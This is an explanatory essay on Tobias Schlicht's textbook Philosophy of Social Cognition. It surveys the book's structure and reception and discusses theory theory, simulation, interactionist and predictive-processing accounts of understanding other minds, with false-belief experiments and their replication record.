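# Tobias Schlicht's Philosophy of Social Cognition and what it implies for artificial agents

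## The book, its question and its reception

Social cognition is the set of abilities a creature uses to understand and deal with others as having minds. People rely on it whenever they arrange to meet or guess why a friend has gone quiet. Philosophers of social cognition ask how one creature can know what another thinks, feels or intends. Tobias Schlicht's *Philosophy of Social Cognition*, which Palgrave Macmillan published in November 2022, is a textbook on their main answers. Schlicht is a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany and has worked on the subject since the late 2000s.

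In a German essay, *Mittendrin statt nur dabei* (2013), Schlicht wrote that in everyday life we assume other people have minds and give up this assumption only in the most extreme cases. He mostly tries to explain how we then reach justified beliefs about what a particular person feels, thinks or intends in a particular situation. He takes it as a fact that we often know this at least roughly, since otherwise ordinary appointments and any project that needs more than one person would fail. Little is lost by setting aside the question of whether others have minds when they are people, but that question is in dispute for chatbots and robots, and a theory built to explain how we know what a particular person thinks may not help answer it.

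### Social cognition, mindreading and two features of mental states

Mindreading is a narrower term than social cognition. It means attributing mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, to another. In *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, Suilin Lavelle, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, uses everyday cases to distinguish the two. Someone queuing for a bus can anticipate what the other passengers and the driver will do because there are conventions for queues and bus drivers, without having to think about anyone's beliefs. Lavelle defines social cognition as whatever cognitive structures help us get around the social world, so this counts as social cognition, but it isn't obviously mindreading.

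Schlicht's essay defines social cognition more narrowly, as the ability to tell what others feel, think and intend, and to use that to make sense of what they do. The bus queue hardly qualifies under this definition. The difference matters because, if most of our dealings with others resemble the queue, even a perfect theory of mindreading would explain only a small part of social life.

Lavelle traces the modern debate back to an experiment with a chimpanzee named Sarah. In the late 1970s, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff showed Sarah short videos in which one of her trainers faced a problem, such as a heater that needed lighting. She then chose from three photographs, only one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in eleven of twelve trials when the video showed her favourite trainer, and in two of eight when it showed her least favourite. Premack and Woodruff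 concluded that she attributed mental states to the trainers. Three philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that the result did not show this, because Sarah could have solved every problem by thinking about the situation itself, such as the unlit heater, without considering what the trainer believed about it.

To close that gap, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed the false-belief test in 1983. A child watches a puppet put chocolate in a drawer and leave. Another character then moves the chocolate to a cupboard. When the puppet comes back, the experimenter asks the child where the puppet will look for the chocolate. A child who considers only where the chocolate actually is will answer "the cupboard", as two- and three-year-olds routinely do. In the Western European and North American groups that psychologists have mostly tested, children start to answer "the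 drawer" at around age four.

Lavelle complains that in the decades that followed, philosophers argued almost entirely over how mindreading works. They took for granted that it consists in attributing propositional attitudes (states like believing or wanting that something is the case), that its purpose is to explain and predict behaviour, and that we do it nearly all the time. Lavelle especially doubts the last assumption. A parent who wants the baby to stop crying isn't necessarily trying to work out what the baby wants, and may simply have learned that a certain toy works.

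The focus on belief also neglected a large part of the mind. Philosophers call a mental state intentional when it is about something, whether or not it involves intending to do anything. The belief that the chocolate is in the drawer is about the chocolate and the drawer. A state has phenomenality, also called phenomenal consciousness or subjective experience, when there is something it is like to be in that state, as there is with a toothache. Many states have both features. Fear of a dog, for example, is about the dog and feels a certain way.

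Schlicht gives this pair of concepts its own section in the introduction to *Soziale Kognition zur Einführung*, his 2018 German textbook. In a 2008 paper, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, he, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen had already argued that phenomenality and content (what a state represents) are distinct and independent features of mental representations. They therefore reject any argument that a state is felt because it represents something.

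If they are right, finding out what someone believes could be quite separate from finding out what it is like to be that person. The false-belief test measures only the first. A child passes the test by working out where the puppet thinks the chocolate is, whether or not being the puppet feels like anything.

### Schlicht's research

Schlicht came to social cognition from the philosophy of consciousness. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* of October 2024, he received his doctorate from Cologne in 2005, held posts in Bochum and Tübingen, and has been Lichtenberg Professor for the philosophy of consciousness and cognition at Bochum since 2014. His first book, published in 2007, was about the explanatory gap, the difficulty of explaining experience in terms of the brain. His Ruhr-Universität Bochum page lists his research areas as consciousness, situated cognition (roughly, how thinking depends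 on the body and its surroundings), social cognition and Kant's theoretical philosophy.

Two of his funded projects are relevant here. The first, "Being addressed as You", ran from 2010 to 2013 and brought him together with psychiatrists, psychologists and neuroscientists. They studied the second-person approach to other minds, which starts from interacting with people rather than observing them. In 2013, several members of the group, including Schlicht, published a widely discussed proposal for a "second-person neuroscience". The later project, INTERACT!, ran from 2021 to 2024 with Schlicht as its speaker and studied new forms of social interaction with intelligent systems, with about two million euros from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

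Schlicht wrote this textbook about other minds while leading a project on machines, but none of its chapter titles is about machines. Neither is the publisher's description, which refers to understanding "the mental life of other sentient creatures". His documented work on artificial agents appears elsewhere, including in a 2022 German book chapter with the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar.

### The textbook and its German predecessor

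The book belongs to the series Palgrave Philosophy Today and has 219 pages, plus thirteen pages of front matter. Its copyright date is 2023, so bibliographies, including Schlicht's own, usually give that year. It is for undergraduates and graduate students on introductory courses, and each chapter ends with further reading and study questions.

According to the publisher, Schlicht tests each theory against the best available data from psychology, neuroscience and psychopathology, the study of mental disorders. Psychopathology is relevant because the theories disagree about which social abilities depend on which, and a condition that impairs one ability but spares others is evidence about this. The German book, for instance, has a section on autism in its chapter on specialised mental systems.

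Schlicht's nine chapters run as follows:

1. *Introduction* opens the book and its question, how we understand the minds of others.
2. *Theory-Theory* is about the view that we attribute mental states by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work.
3. *Modularity-Theories* deals with the proposal that mindreading depends on specialised, largely innate mental systems.
4. *Simulation-Theories* covers the idea that we understand others by using our own mind as a model of theirs.
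5. *Empathy-Theories* concerns accounts on which we understand others by feeling our way into their situation or sharing in their experience.
6. *Enactivist Theory* turns to a branch of interactionism, the family of views on which understanding others rests first on engaging with them.
7. *Predictive Processing Theories* applies to other people the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its model of the world when a prediction fails.
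8. *The Puzzle of False Belief Understanding* takes up the ability that the test with the chocolate is meant to measure.
9. *Conclusion and new challenges* ends the book.

The puzzle in the eighth chapter is probably one Schlicht had already described in the 2013 essay. Most children pass the spoken test of false belief only at four or five, but studies of where and how long infants look suggest some implicit grasp of it from about eighteen months. Either infants understand something that three-year-olds cannot yet put into an answer, or the two kinds of test measure different things.

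Schlicht's 2018 German book, *Soziale Kognition zur Einführung*, has only five chapters: an introduction, then one each on theory theories, modularity theories, simulation theories and enactivist theories. The English book keeps that order but gives more prominence to three topics that were sections within chapters of the German book.

| Topic | In the German book (2018) | In the English book (2022) |
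|---|---|---|
| Empathy | A closing section of about 15 pages in the simulation chapter, which also opens with Theodor Lipps's older theory of empathy | Chapter 5 |
| Predictive processing | A section of about 14 pages in the enactivist chapter, "The brain as a prediction machine" | Chapter 7 |
| False-belief understanding | Most likely the section of about 33 pages on implicit and explicit mindreading, in the modularity chapter | Chapter 8 |
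| Pluralism | The closing section, about 7 pages | In no chapter title |

Of these changes, the move of empathy out of the simulation chapter is the most interesting for the theory. In the 2013 essay, Schlicht observed that the older word "empathy" already commits its user to a particular process, taking over the other's perspective or living through the other's feelings. "Social cognition" leaves open how we understand others. A separate chapter treats empathy as a rival account that may or may not be a kind of simulation. The new place of predictive processing similarly separates it from enactivism, since a reader in 2018 could easily have taken it for an appendix to that view. The publisher now advertises in-depth engagement with both.

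Pluralism, the view that people understand others in several ways and that none of them is the default, is harder to trace from one book to the other. The German book ends on it, under the heading "conclusion and outlook". It doesn't appear in the English chapter titles, but that is weak evidence that Schlicht changed his mind, because the final chapter, "Conclusion and new challenges", would be the obvious place for it. Other topics from the German book carried over without a chapter title of their own. Mirror neurons, nerve cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, have a long section in the German book's simulation chapter and are among the bookseller's keywords for the English edition.

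### Reception

The publisher prints three endorsements. Lavelle praises Schlicht for presenting both phenomenological perspectives, which start from careful description of experience, and analytic ones, which put more weight on the analysis of concepts and arguments. Lavelle also attributes the book's clarity to Schlicht's knowledge of the history behind current theories. Perner, the co-inventor of the false-belief test, likes that the book goes straight to the foundational issues and still covers enough empirical detail to evaluate the theories. He recommends it to cognitive scientists of every kind. Stephen Butterfill, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, also praises the mix of traditions and adds that Schlicht makes accessible some perspectives that other writers overlook or present obscurely.

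All three know the field well and had worked with Schlicht. His CV lists a German, Austrian and Swiss research project with Perner from 2018 to 2021, on how people come to understand actions and reasons, and the two also signed a joint commentary in 2021. Schlicht hosted Lavelle in Bochum on a Humboldt fellowship in 2022 and 2023, so the book came out during or close to her stay. Butterfill took part in two workshops that Schlicht organised in 2018, and Perner was at one of them. These ties don't make the praise insincere, and publishers ask for endorsements from people who are likely to give them. But given the ties, and because none of the three disputes a particular claim, the endorsements are good evidence of what the book covers and rather poor evidence of whether its arguments hold up.

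A limited search found no independent review of the English book and no paper that uses or disputes it. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Team Publications* lists a 2025 Chinese translation.

The German predecessor, *Soziale Kognition zur Einführung*, did get a review. In December 2018, Steve Ayan called it readable, well founded and helpful in a field that has many names for the same ability. His summary divides the theories into those that say we form a fairly fixed representation of the other person and enactivist ones that say we get by with "flexible simulations" and similar processes. Grouping simulation with enactivism is misleading, because Schlicht gives simulation its own chapter, well before enactivism, and in the 2013 essay he treats it as one of the two traditional positions that the enactivist approach was meant to replace.

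## Understanding others by theory, specialised systems or simulation

The other traditional position was theory theory, and its dispute with simulation theory dominated philosophical work on other minds from the mid-1980s. Schlicht treats modularity theory separately, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* classes it as a branch of theory theory. An everyday example can be used to compare all three. Nora leaves her keys in her desk drawer and goes to a meeting. While she is out, someone hangs them on a hook by the door, and her colleague Ben sees it happen. When Nora comes back and wants to go home, Ben expects her to open the drawer, although he knows the keys are no longer there.

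### Theory theory and the child as scientist

In a review of the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, Cooper compares predicting people with testing a bridge. An engineer can find out whether a bridge will withstand the wind by calculating from the laws of physics or by putting a scale model in a wind tunnel. Theory theorists think mindreading resembles the calculation.

Ben starts from what he has observed, which is that Nora put the keys in the drawer and was away when someone moved them. He also has general knowledge about minds, most of it tacit. For example, people tend to believe that things are where they last saw them, and people who want something look where they believe it is. So he infers that Nora believes the keys are in the drawer and will therefore open it. But such generalisations have endless exceptions (Nora may be distracted, or may have asked someone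 to move the keys), and nobody has managed to write down the whole theory.

On the child-as-scientist version, which the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended in the early 1990s, children acquire this knowledge roughly as scientists do, by holding a theory, explaining away the evidence against it for a while, and then replacing it. The false-belief test seemed to show this change under way. In 1983, Wimmer and Perner told each child two stories. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains few of the mistakes, since the four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases. Children who answered correctly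 usually also said that a character who wanted to mislead a rival would send the rival to the place where, unknown to the character, the object really was.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children moved from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, across countries and versions of the task. A child who guessed would be right half the time, so the younger children, who scored below chance, were not guessing. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief itself changes, and that simpler versions of the task don't remove the age trend.

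Gopnik and others later described this learning with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far new evidence should shift one's confidence. Suppose Ben is 80% confident that Nora believes the keys are in the drawer, and gives 20% to her believing they are on the hook, because someone may have told her. She then walks to her desk. He thinks she would do that with a probability of 0.9 if she believed the keys were in the drawer, and 0.3 if she believed they were on the hook, since she might want something else from the desk. His new confidence in the drawer is

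(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92.

The same rule can describe a child who changes theories. Suppose a child is 90% confident that people look for things where the things are, and 10% confident that they look where they think the things are. She then sees someone search an empty box, which is eight times as likely on the second theory as on the first. Her confidence in the second theory rises to 47%, and after another such event to 88%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how steadily accumulating evidence could change a child's answers fairly suddenly.

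According to Schlosser (2008), *Review of "Simulating Minds"*, Goldman objects that scientists rarely all arrive at the same theory at the same time, whereas children do so at roughly the same age. A Bayesian can reply that children share their evidence and starting assumptions. This is reasonable, but the more the starting assumptions explain, the closer the view comes to saying that much of the theory is innate.

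There is also some doubt about what older children have learned. In a control version of the test, the character watches the object move and so has a true belief. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) discuss the odd finding that three-year-olds typically pass this version, while many older children who pass the false-belief version fail it. Sceptics suspect the older children rely on a crude rule, such as "someone who has been away will get it wrong". Alternatively, the question may be so easy that a child who has just seen the character watch the move looks for a catch.

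### Specialised systems and the claim about autism

Simon Baron-Cohen, a psychologist at Cambridge, proposed in the 1990s that mindreading depends on four mechanisms that mature rather than being learned. An intentionality detector interprets movement as aimed at a goal. An eye-direction detector registers where someone is looking and interprets this as seeing. A shared-attention mechanism combines their outputs to register that one is attending to the same thing as another person. The theory-of-mind mechanism, which matures last, represents states such as believing and pretending. In Ben's case, the first two register that Nora is heading for the desk and looking at it, and the last represents her belief that the keys are in the drawer. Ben doesn't need to have learned any generalisation about people.

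Leslie (1994) developed a related account of the mechanism for belief. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?* (Wang and Leslie, 2016) presents a more recent version that also explains the typical error. Most people's beliefs about ordinary things are true, so it is sensible to assume at first that others share one's own beliefs. Ben would initially assume that Nora believes the keys are on the hook, and would then have to override that assumption. Wang and Leslie found this bias in the eye movements of preschoolers and adults. If they are right, a three-year-old who fails the test may have the concept of belief but be unable to override the default.

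The best-known evidence for a specialised system comes from autism. In 1985, Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave a version of the test with two dolls, Sally and Anne, to 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down syndrome and 27 typically developing preschoolers. Twenty-three of the preschoolers and 12 of the children with Down syndrome passed. Only 4 of the autistic children did, although their average mental age was the highest of the three groups. All the children could say where the marble was and where it had been. Baron-Cohen later traced the difficulty in most cases to the shared-attention mechanism, which on his account supplies input to the theory-of-mind mechanism.

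The experiment shows that general intelligence is not enough to pass, but it is much weaker evidence that autistic children have a damaged module. Four of the autistic children passed, and later work found that those with good language skills often do. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign fluently also pass years late, and nobody thinks they were born without a mindreading module. Children can fail for reasons other than a poor grasp of belief. Bloom and German (2000) list the test's other requirements, which include following two characters, remembering two locations and understanding that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should look.

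Schlosser reports Goldman's more general objection that a module in the strict sense works only on its own restricted information, whereas mindreading draws on anything the observer knows. For example, Ben may change his mind about what Nora believes if he remembers that her phone buzzed during the meeting and that the person who moved the keys is considerate.

### The puzzle of the infants

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that infants show signs of understanding belief, which they should not do if children acquire the concept at about four. They tested 56 infants aged 15 months, who watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved, in some cases without her seeing it. When the woman had a false belief about where the toy was, the infants looked longer if she reached for the box that actually held it (Zimmer 2025, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical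 and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*). Researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief.

In 2007, Victoria Southgate and two colleagues then tested where 25-month-olds look *before* a person reaches. The result became one of the most influential in the field, although it came from only 20 children, ten in each condition. Later evidence came from other kinds of behaviour. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with a total of 118 toddlers aged 15 months. The toddlers preferred a character who tried to help someone get a toy and opened the wrong box only because she had not seen the toy move.

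The puzzle in Schlicht's eighth chapter is therefore why children pass one kind of test more than two years before the other. The evidence from infants has since become much weaker. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the 2007 result, even with some of the original researchers on the team. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds on four measures, and the results for anticipatory looking and spontaneous communication did not replicate. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy gathered 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failures and partial replications outnumbered full successes.

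The largest test so far comes from ManyBabies 2, a consortium in which Baillargeon and Southgate worked with researchers who had failed to replicate the early findings. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report on 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults who watched an animation of a bear chasing a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box, then switches to the other. In the knowledge condition the bear sees the switch, and in the ignorance condition it does not see the mouse enter either box. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the researchers measure which exit the participants watch.

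Anyone who keeps track of what the bear knows should watch the mouse's exit more in the knowledge condition. The estimates in the full report, part of Zimmer's dissertation, are roughly as follows.

| Share of looking time spent on the mouse's exit | Bear knows | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as the researchers had predicted, but the toddlers did the reverse, and nobody has a good explanation for this. The toddlers may have lost track of the bear, because they mostly watched the mouse, while adults in the knowledge condition glanced back and forth between the two. The timing of the two conditions also differed slightly. The researchers warn against concluding that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance. The study didn't test false belief, because the consortium wanted to establish this simpler distinction first.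 Still, since more than 500 toddlers did not show the simpler ability on this kind of measure, results from ten infants per condition are very weak evidence that infants understand false belief.

### Rival explanations, and "Teleology first"

Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) conclude from the infant results that infants understand false belief, and argue that younger children fail the spoken test because of its other demands. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, argues that these children fail because they do not realise that the adult is asking about what someone thinks. Sceptics reply that infants could succeed by using a simple rule about behaviour, such as "people search where they last saw the thing", without any idea of belief. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) add that an infant could pass some of the tasks just by registering that a person is ignorant.

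In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for understanding others. The early system is fast and inflexible and tracks something simpler than belief, while the later one tracks beliefs themselves and depends on language and self-control. This would explain why early abilities have odd limits. For instance, in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024) found that toddlers keep track of what someone can see but not of how it looks to that person. But according to *Flexible Goal Attribution*, infants attribute goals much more flexibly than the early system should allow. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose two developmental steps instead of two systems. Toddlers first understand a mistaken person in practice, by interacting with them, and only at preschool age can they step back and judge that the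 person's view is wrong.

Schlicht's own contribution is *Teleology first* (Schlicht, Brandl and colleagues, 2021), a short commentary with nine co-authors, among them Perner and Newen. It responds to a proposal that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. Schlicht and his colleagues object that the comparison depends on how one defines knowledge. A wide definition might count any animal that reacts to what another has seen as attributing knowledge, which makes the comparison unfair because the proposal defines belief narrowly. If knowledge is defined narrowly too, the evidence does not support the claim. They propose instead that children grasp goals before they grasp either knowledge or belief.

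"Teleology", in the technical sense that comes from Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler, means explaining an action by the facts that make it a good thing to do, without considering how those facts appear to the person acting. Suppose a three-year-old were watching in Ben's place. Nora needs her keys and they are on the hook, so she should go to the hook, and the child predicts that she will. This explains why three-year-olds are wrong so consistently. It also requires less of them than theory theory does, because they treat the goal as a state of affairs worth bringing about and not yet as a desire in Nora's head.

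If young children think of goals as simply what ought to happen, they should have trouble with competition, where two people have opposed goals. Perner's group tested this with a game, described in Scientia's *Child's Play* (2017), in which each child builds a stack of beads and can take beads from a shared pile or from the other player. Children who passed the false-belief test were much more likely to take the other player's beads. Theory theorists had expected competitiveness to come earlier, along with an understanding of desire. The result favours teleology, though a correlation between two abilities that both improve with age is not strong evidence.

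The philosopher Pierre Jacob raises a harder problem in Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*. In a 2009 experiment, 18-month-olds saw a man struggle to open an empty box that he wrongly believed contained his toy, and they tended to fetch the toy from the other box. Jacob asks how they could see that he had the wrong box without representing what he believed. His objection is a good one if the finding is sound, but at least one attempt to replicate it has failed. The ManyBabies results, published four years after Jacob's commentary, partly support teleology. Toddlers looked towards the exit where the bear had good reason to go, whether or not it knew where the mouse was, but they did so more when the bear was ignorant, which teleology does not explain.

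### Simulation, imagined and automatic

Simulation theorists compare understanding others to testing a model in a wind tunnel. Jane Heal and Robert Gordon proposed the idea independently in 1986, and Goldman's *Simulating Minds* is its most thorough defence. On his account, Ben needs no laws of psychology to understand Nora because he can use his own mind as a model. He imagines wanting the keys and believing that they are in the drawer, then feeds these pretend states into the decision-making process he uses for himself. The process produces a decision to open the drawer, which he attributes to Nora instead of acting on it.

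For the simulation to work, he has to set aside his own knowledge. If he uses the fact that the keys are on the hook, he will predict that Nora goes to the hook. Goldman therefore counts people's well-documented tendency to project their own knowledge onto others as evidence for simulation. But Wang and Leslie explain the same tendency as a sensible default within a modular theory, which weakens this evidence.

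Schlosser points out a more basic gap. Before Ben can pretend to believe that the keys are in the drawer, he must work out that this is the belief to pretend. Simulation takes him from Nora's belief to her next action, but it leaves unexplained how he identified her belief. A theory theorist can start from what Nora did and saw. Goldman might say that Ben imagines having seen what she saw and lets his own mind form the belief, but Ben would then need to know which parts of her situation matter. Tooming (2015), in *Without pretense*, doubts that there are pretend desires, distinct from real ones, for Ben to use.

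All this is high-level simulation, which is usually voluntary and conscious. Goldman's low-level simulation is fast and automatic and involves no pretence. When Nora finds the drawer empty and her face falls, Ben recognises her dismay partly because some of the brain processes that produce dismay in him become active. The best evidence concerns disgust. A patient with damage to the insula, a region involved in feeling disgust, felt less of it and had trouble recognising it in other people's faces. But Ben could recognise dismay this way and still have no idea what Nora believed. *Drawing the boundary between low-level and high-level mindreading* (de Vignemont, 2009) questions how Goldman separates the two levels. One can also ask what unites them, since their only common feature is that something in the observer resembles something in the person observed.

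### What mirror neurons show

Goldman builds low-level simulation on mirror neurons, which researchers in Parma discovered in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s. Recordings from single cells show that part of a monkey's system for controlling movement is active when it only watches an action. In people the evidence is mostly indirect and comes from brain scans, which show that the same region is active during acting and watching, but not that the same cells are. Schlosser points out that Goldman makes a similar mistake when he concludes that the same mechanism controls imagined and real hand movements because the same *half* of the brain controls both.

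Even perfect mirroring would leave most of the drawer scene unexplained, because Nora's hand makes the same movement whether she wants her keys or a stapler, and whether her belief about the drawer is true or false. Mirror neuron activity also does not establish whether matching comes before interpretation, since an observer may need to interpret an action before the motor system can match it. In their review *'Obsessed with goals'*, the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely say they think simulation works well for following and predicting an action as it unfolds, but that learning a new way of reaching a goal from someone else requires teleological reasoning.

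### Newen and Schlicht against Goldman

In *Understanding other minds* (2009), Newen and Schlicht criticise several theories briefly and Goldman's at length, then outline a replacement, the person model theory, on which we understand people through stored models of individuals and groups. Newen clarifies the disagreement with Goldman in a later account, *The person model theory*. Simulation theorists base all understanding of others on understanding oneself. Newen asks what then explains the difference between understanding someone we know well and understanding a stranger.

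The drawer scene can show why this is a problem. Suppose Nora always checks her coat before anything else, and Ben never does. If he simulates her using his own habits, he wrongly predicts that she will look in the drawer first. He can correct the simulation by adding her habit, but that requires knowing something about Nora, and once he knows it, he hardly needs to simulate her.

Goldman does not appear to have replied in print, but his book suggests a partial answer. It defends a hybrid theory in which people understand others largely by simulation and use theorising where simulation falls short. He could accept that Ben uses what he knows about Nora but insist that Ben still uses simulation to turn that knowledge into a prediction. In a 2010 review of Daniel Hutto's *Folk Psychological Narratives*, Schlicht wrote that practically nobody still defended either theory in its pure form. But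 a hybrid theory is much harder to refute, since any case that simulation cannot explain can be attributed to theorising instead.

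## Understanding others by perception, interaction and prediction, and Schlicht's own position

Theory theory, simulation theory and their hybrids all assume that an observer cannot see another person's beliefs and feelings and has to work them out from what that person does. In 1980 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that such theories, and the experiments that go with them, concern a passive onlooker who never tests a judgement by dealing with the person. Schlicht quotes him with approval in the 2013 essay and finds the same fault in the false-belief test, where the puppet cannot respond to the child. People do respond to someone who is trying to understand them, and often make it easier.

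In a continuation of the drawer scene, Nora opens the drawer, finds it empty and frowns. Ben sees that she is frustrated and points to the hook, and she takes her keys and leaves. He has understood her well enough to help, though he may not have thought about her beliefs at all.

### Perceiving what others feel

On the direct-perception view, Ben sees Nora's frustration much as he sees that the drawer is open. The German philosopher Max Scheler argued in the early twentieth century that we perceive joy in a smile and shame in a blush. Shaun Gallagher, the view's best-known current defender, compares this to seeing your own car, which you recognize without first seeing a red shape and then inferring that it is yours. The comparison works only if part of the emotion is visible, so defenders hold that frowning is part of being frustrated, rather than merely an effect of a hidden state.

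A similar idea underlies the phenomenological account of empathy. Scheler and Edith Stein held that to empathise is to experience a feeling as someone else's, which doesn't require having it oneself. Ben can be aware of Nora's frustration while feeling only amusement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some phenomenologists emphatically reject the view of Theodor Lipps, who made empathy a central concept in the study of other minds and took it to be a kind of resonance, in which the observer's mind echoes the other person's. Martin Heidegger objected even to the word "empathy", because it suggests a self that starts out closed off from others and must then find a way into their minds. Schlicht agrees that there is no such gap, but points out that we still have to explain which abilities give us access to other people.

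Seeing that someone is frustrated may feel immediate but still depend on a lot of unconscious processing. Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, argue that this processing could be what the older theories describe. The observer's brain might use stored information about faces, as theory theorists would expect, or the observer's own emotional system, as simulation theorists would. Some of these theorists already accept that we often simply see what people feel. Peter Carruthers, who defends a modular version of theory theory, writes that we often see a person as pleased at a compliment, and Jane Heal wrote in 1995 that her simulationism did not rule out direct perception.

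Gallagher objects in *The new hybrids* that such combinations accept directness only as a matter of how things feel and keep tacit inference underneath. But the brain also computes depth from two flat images, and we still count as seeing depth. If the processing behind seeing frustration is similar, Ben does perceive Nora's frustration. Direct perception can then still be correct as a claim about what we perceive, but it is no longer an alternative to theory and simulation as an account of how the brain does it.

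Schlicht has other doubts about Gallagher's account, which allows perception to draw on rich background knowledge, as when someone sees a car as *theirs*. The more knowledge the account allows, the closer it comes to theory theory, and the less plausible it is that young infants perceive others in this way. Beliefs are also a problem, because they have no typical bodily expression. As Nora walks to her desk, nothing in her face shows that she thinks the keys are in the drawer. Gallagher accepts that we cannot perceive every mental state and relies on other abilities to explain how we understand beliefs.

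### Interaction as a cause or a part of understanding

Those abilities are part of Gallagher's interaction theory, which borrows two stages of development from the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen. In the first year, babies exchange looks, sounds and gestures with the people who care for them. From about nine months they also share attention to objects, for instance by pointing at a toy. Gallagher adds, following the philosopher Daniel Hutto, that children later learn from stories how people act for reasons. Adults keep all these abilities and, on his account, rarely need to theorise or simulate.

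Overgaard and Michael accept that we often manage without considering anyone's mental states, as when we deal with a waiter. But they think Gallagher greatly underestimates how often we do consider them. On a first date, people constantly try to tell whether the other person is bored or enjoying the evening. They do this while interacting, not because the interaction has broken down. Understanding others also doesn't always require interaction. Five-year-olds usually pass the false-belief test as onlookers, and films would be dull if we couldn't tell what the characters felt.

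They also reject as a straw man the charge that theory and simulation turn us into spectators. Alison Gopnik, who thinks of children as little scientists, has looked for the origins of mindreading in babies' interactions with other people. This is a fair reply to the claim that theory theorists must ignore interaction. But for Gopnik, interaction supplies the child with evidence, and the understanding itself happens in the child's head.

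Enactivists dispute this. They hold that cognition consists in a living being's active dealings with its surroundings. In 2010 Hanne De Jaegher, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Gallagher argued that an interaction can itself be part of social cognition, and can even replace processes inside the individual. Their main example was an experiment that Malika Auvray and colleagues published in 2009. Two blindfolded people each used a computer mouse to move a sensor along the same virtual line, and felt a tap on the finger whenever they met an object. The object could be the other person's sensor, a "shadow" that copied that sensor's movements at a fixed distance, or something stationary. The participants had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

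Most clicks were correct because the two sensors met each other far more often than either met a shadow. On any single encounter, people were as likely to click for the shadow as for the real sensor. When the sensors touched, both people felt it and turned back, whereas someone whose shadow was touched felt nothing and moved on. The success therefore came from how the two people interacted, and neither could tell the other's sensor from the shadow.

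Overgaard and Michael reply that the interaction only produced more occasions for clicking. Each person may have followed a simple rule, such as "if it moves, it's the other player". Electric shocks that kept the two sensors close together would also have raised the share of correct clicks, but nobody would call the shocks part of anyone's social understanding. In a later version of the experiment, each object had its own sound, and people learned to tell the partner from the shadow by how each responded. Overgaard and Michael accept that interaction was part of the process here, but each person still had to interpret the sounds. This concedes something to the enactivists, but it does not support the idea that interaction replaces what happens in individual heads. Herschbach's *On the role of social interaction in social cognition* also criticises the enactivist claim and proposes to explain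 the role of interaction in terms of mechanisms.

Judith Martens and Schlicht raise a different problem in *Individualism versus interactionism about social understanding* (2017). Interactionists explain social understanding by the ability to do things together. But doing something together requires treating the other as a possible partner, which already takes some social understanding, so the explanation risks being circular. Martens and Schlicht try to avoid this by starting from a more basic ability. Infants perceive people differently from objects, and they perceive opportunities to interact with people, which Martens and Schlicht call social affordances. (An affordance is a possibility for action that something offers a particular creature. For example, a cup offers a creature with hands the possibility of grasping it.) A baby who sees a smile as something to respond to doesn't yet need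 a concept of happiness.

This ability belongs to the individual infant, so accepting the solution means giving up the stronger enactivist claim that interaction comes first. The solution also leaves open how infants come to perceive people in this way. If the ability is innate, then Martens and Schlicht's account of the very start of development is fairly close to modularity theory, although what they take to be innate is much simpler than a mechanism for representing beliefs.

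### Other people as something to predict

Predictive processing is meant to explain perception, inference and action in a single account. *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* describes the brain, on this view, as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the state of the level below. The lowest level predicts sensory signals, and the highest holds very general expectations. When a prediction is wrong, how much it changes depends on precision, which is roughly how reliable the brain takes the prediction and the incoming signal to be.

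A simple case illustrates the weighting. Suppose Ben expects Nora's annoyance to be 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but her face suggests 8. If the evidence from her face is three times as precise as his expectation, his new estimate is

(1 × 2 + 3 × 8) / (1 + 3) = 6.5.

If he sees her only dimly through a glass door, the weights might be reversed. The estimate would then be (3 × 2 + 1 × 8) / 4 = 3.5, so the same frown would have much less effect on it.

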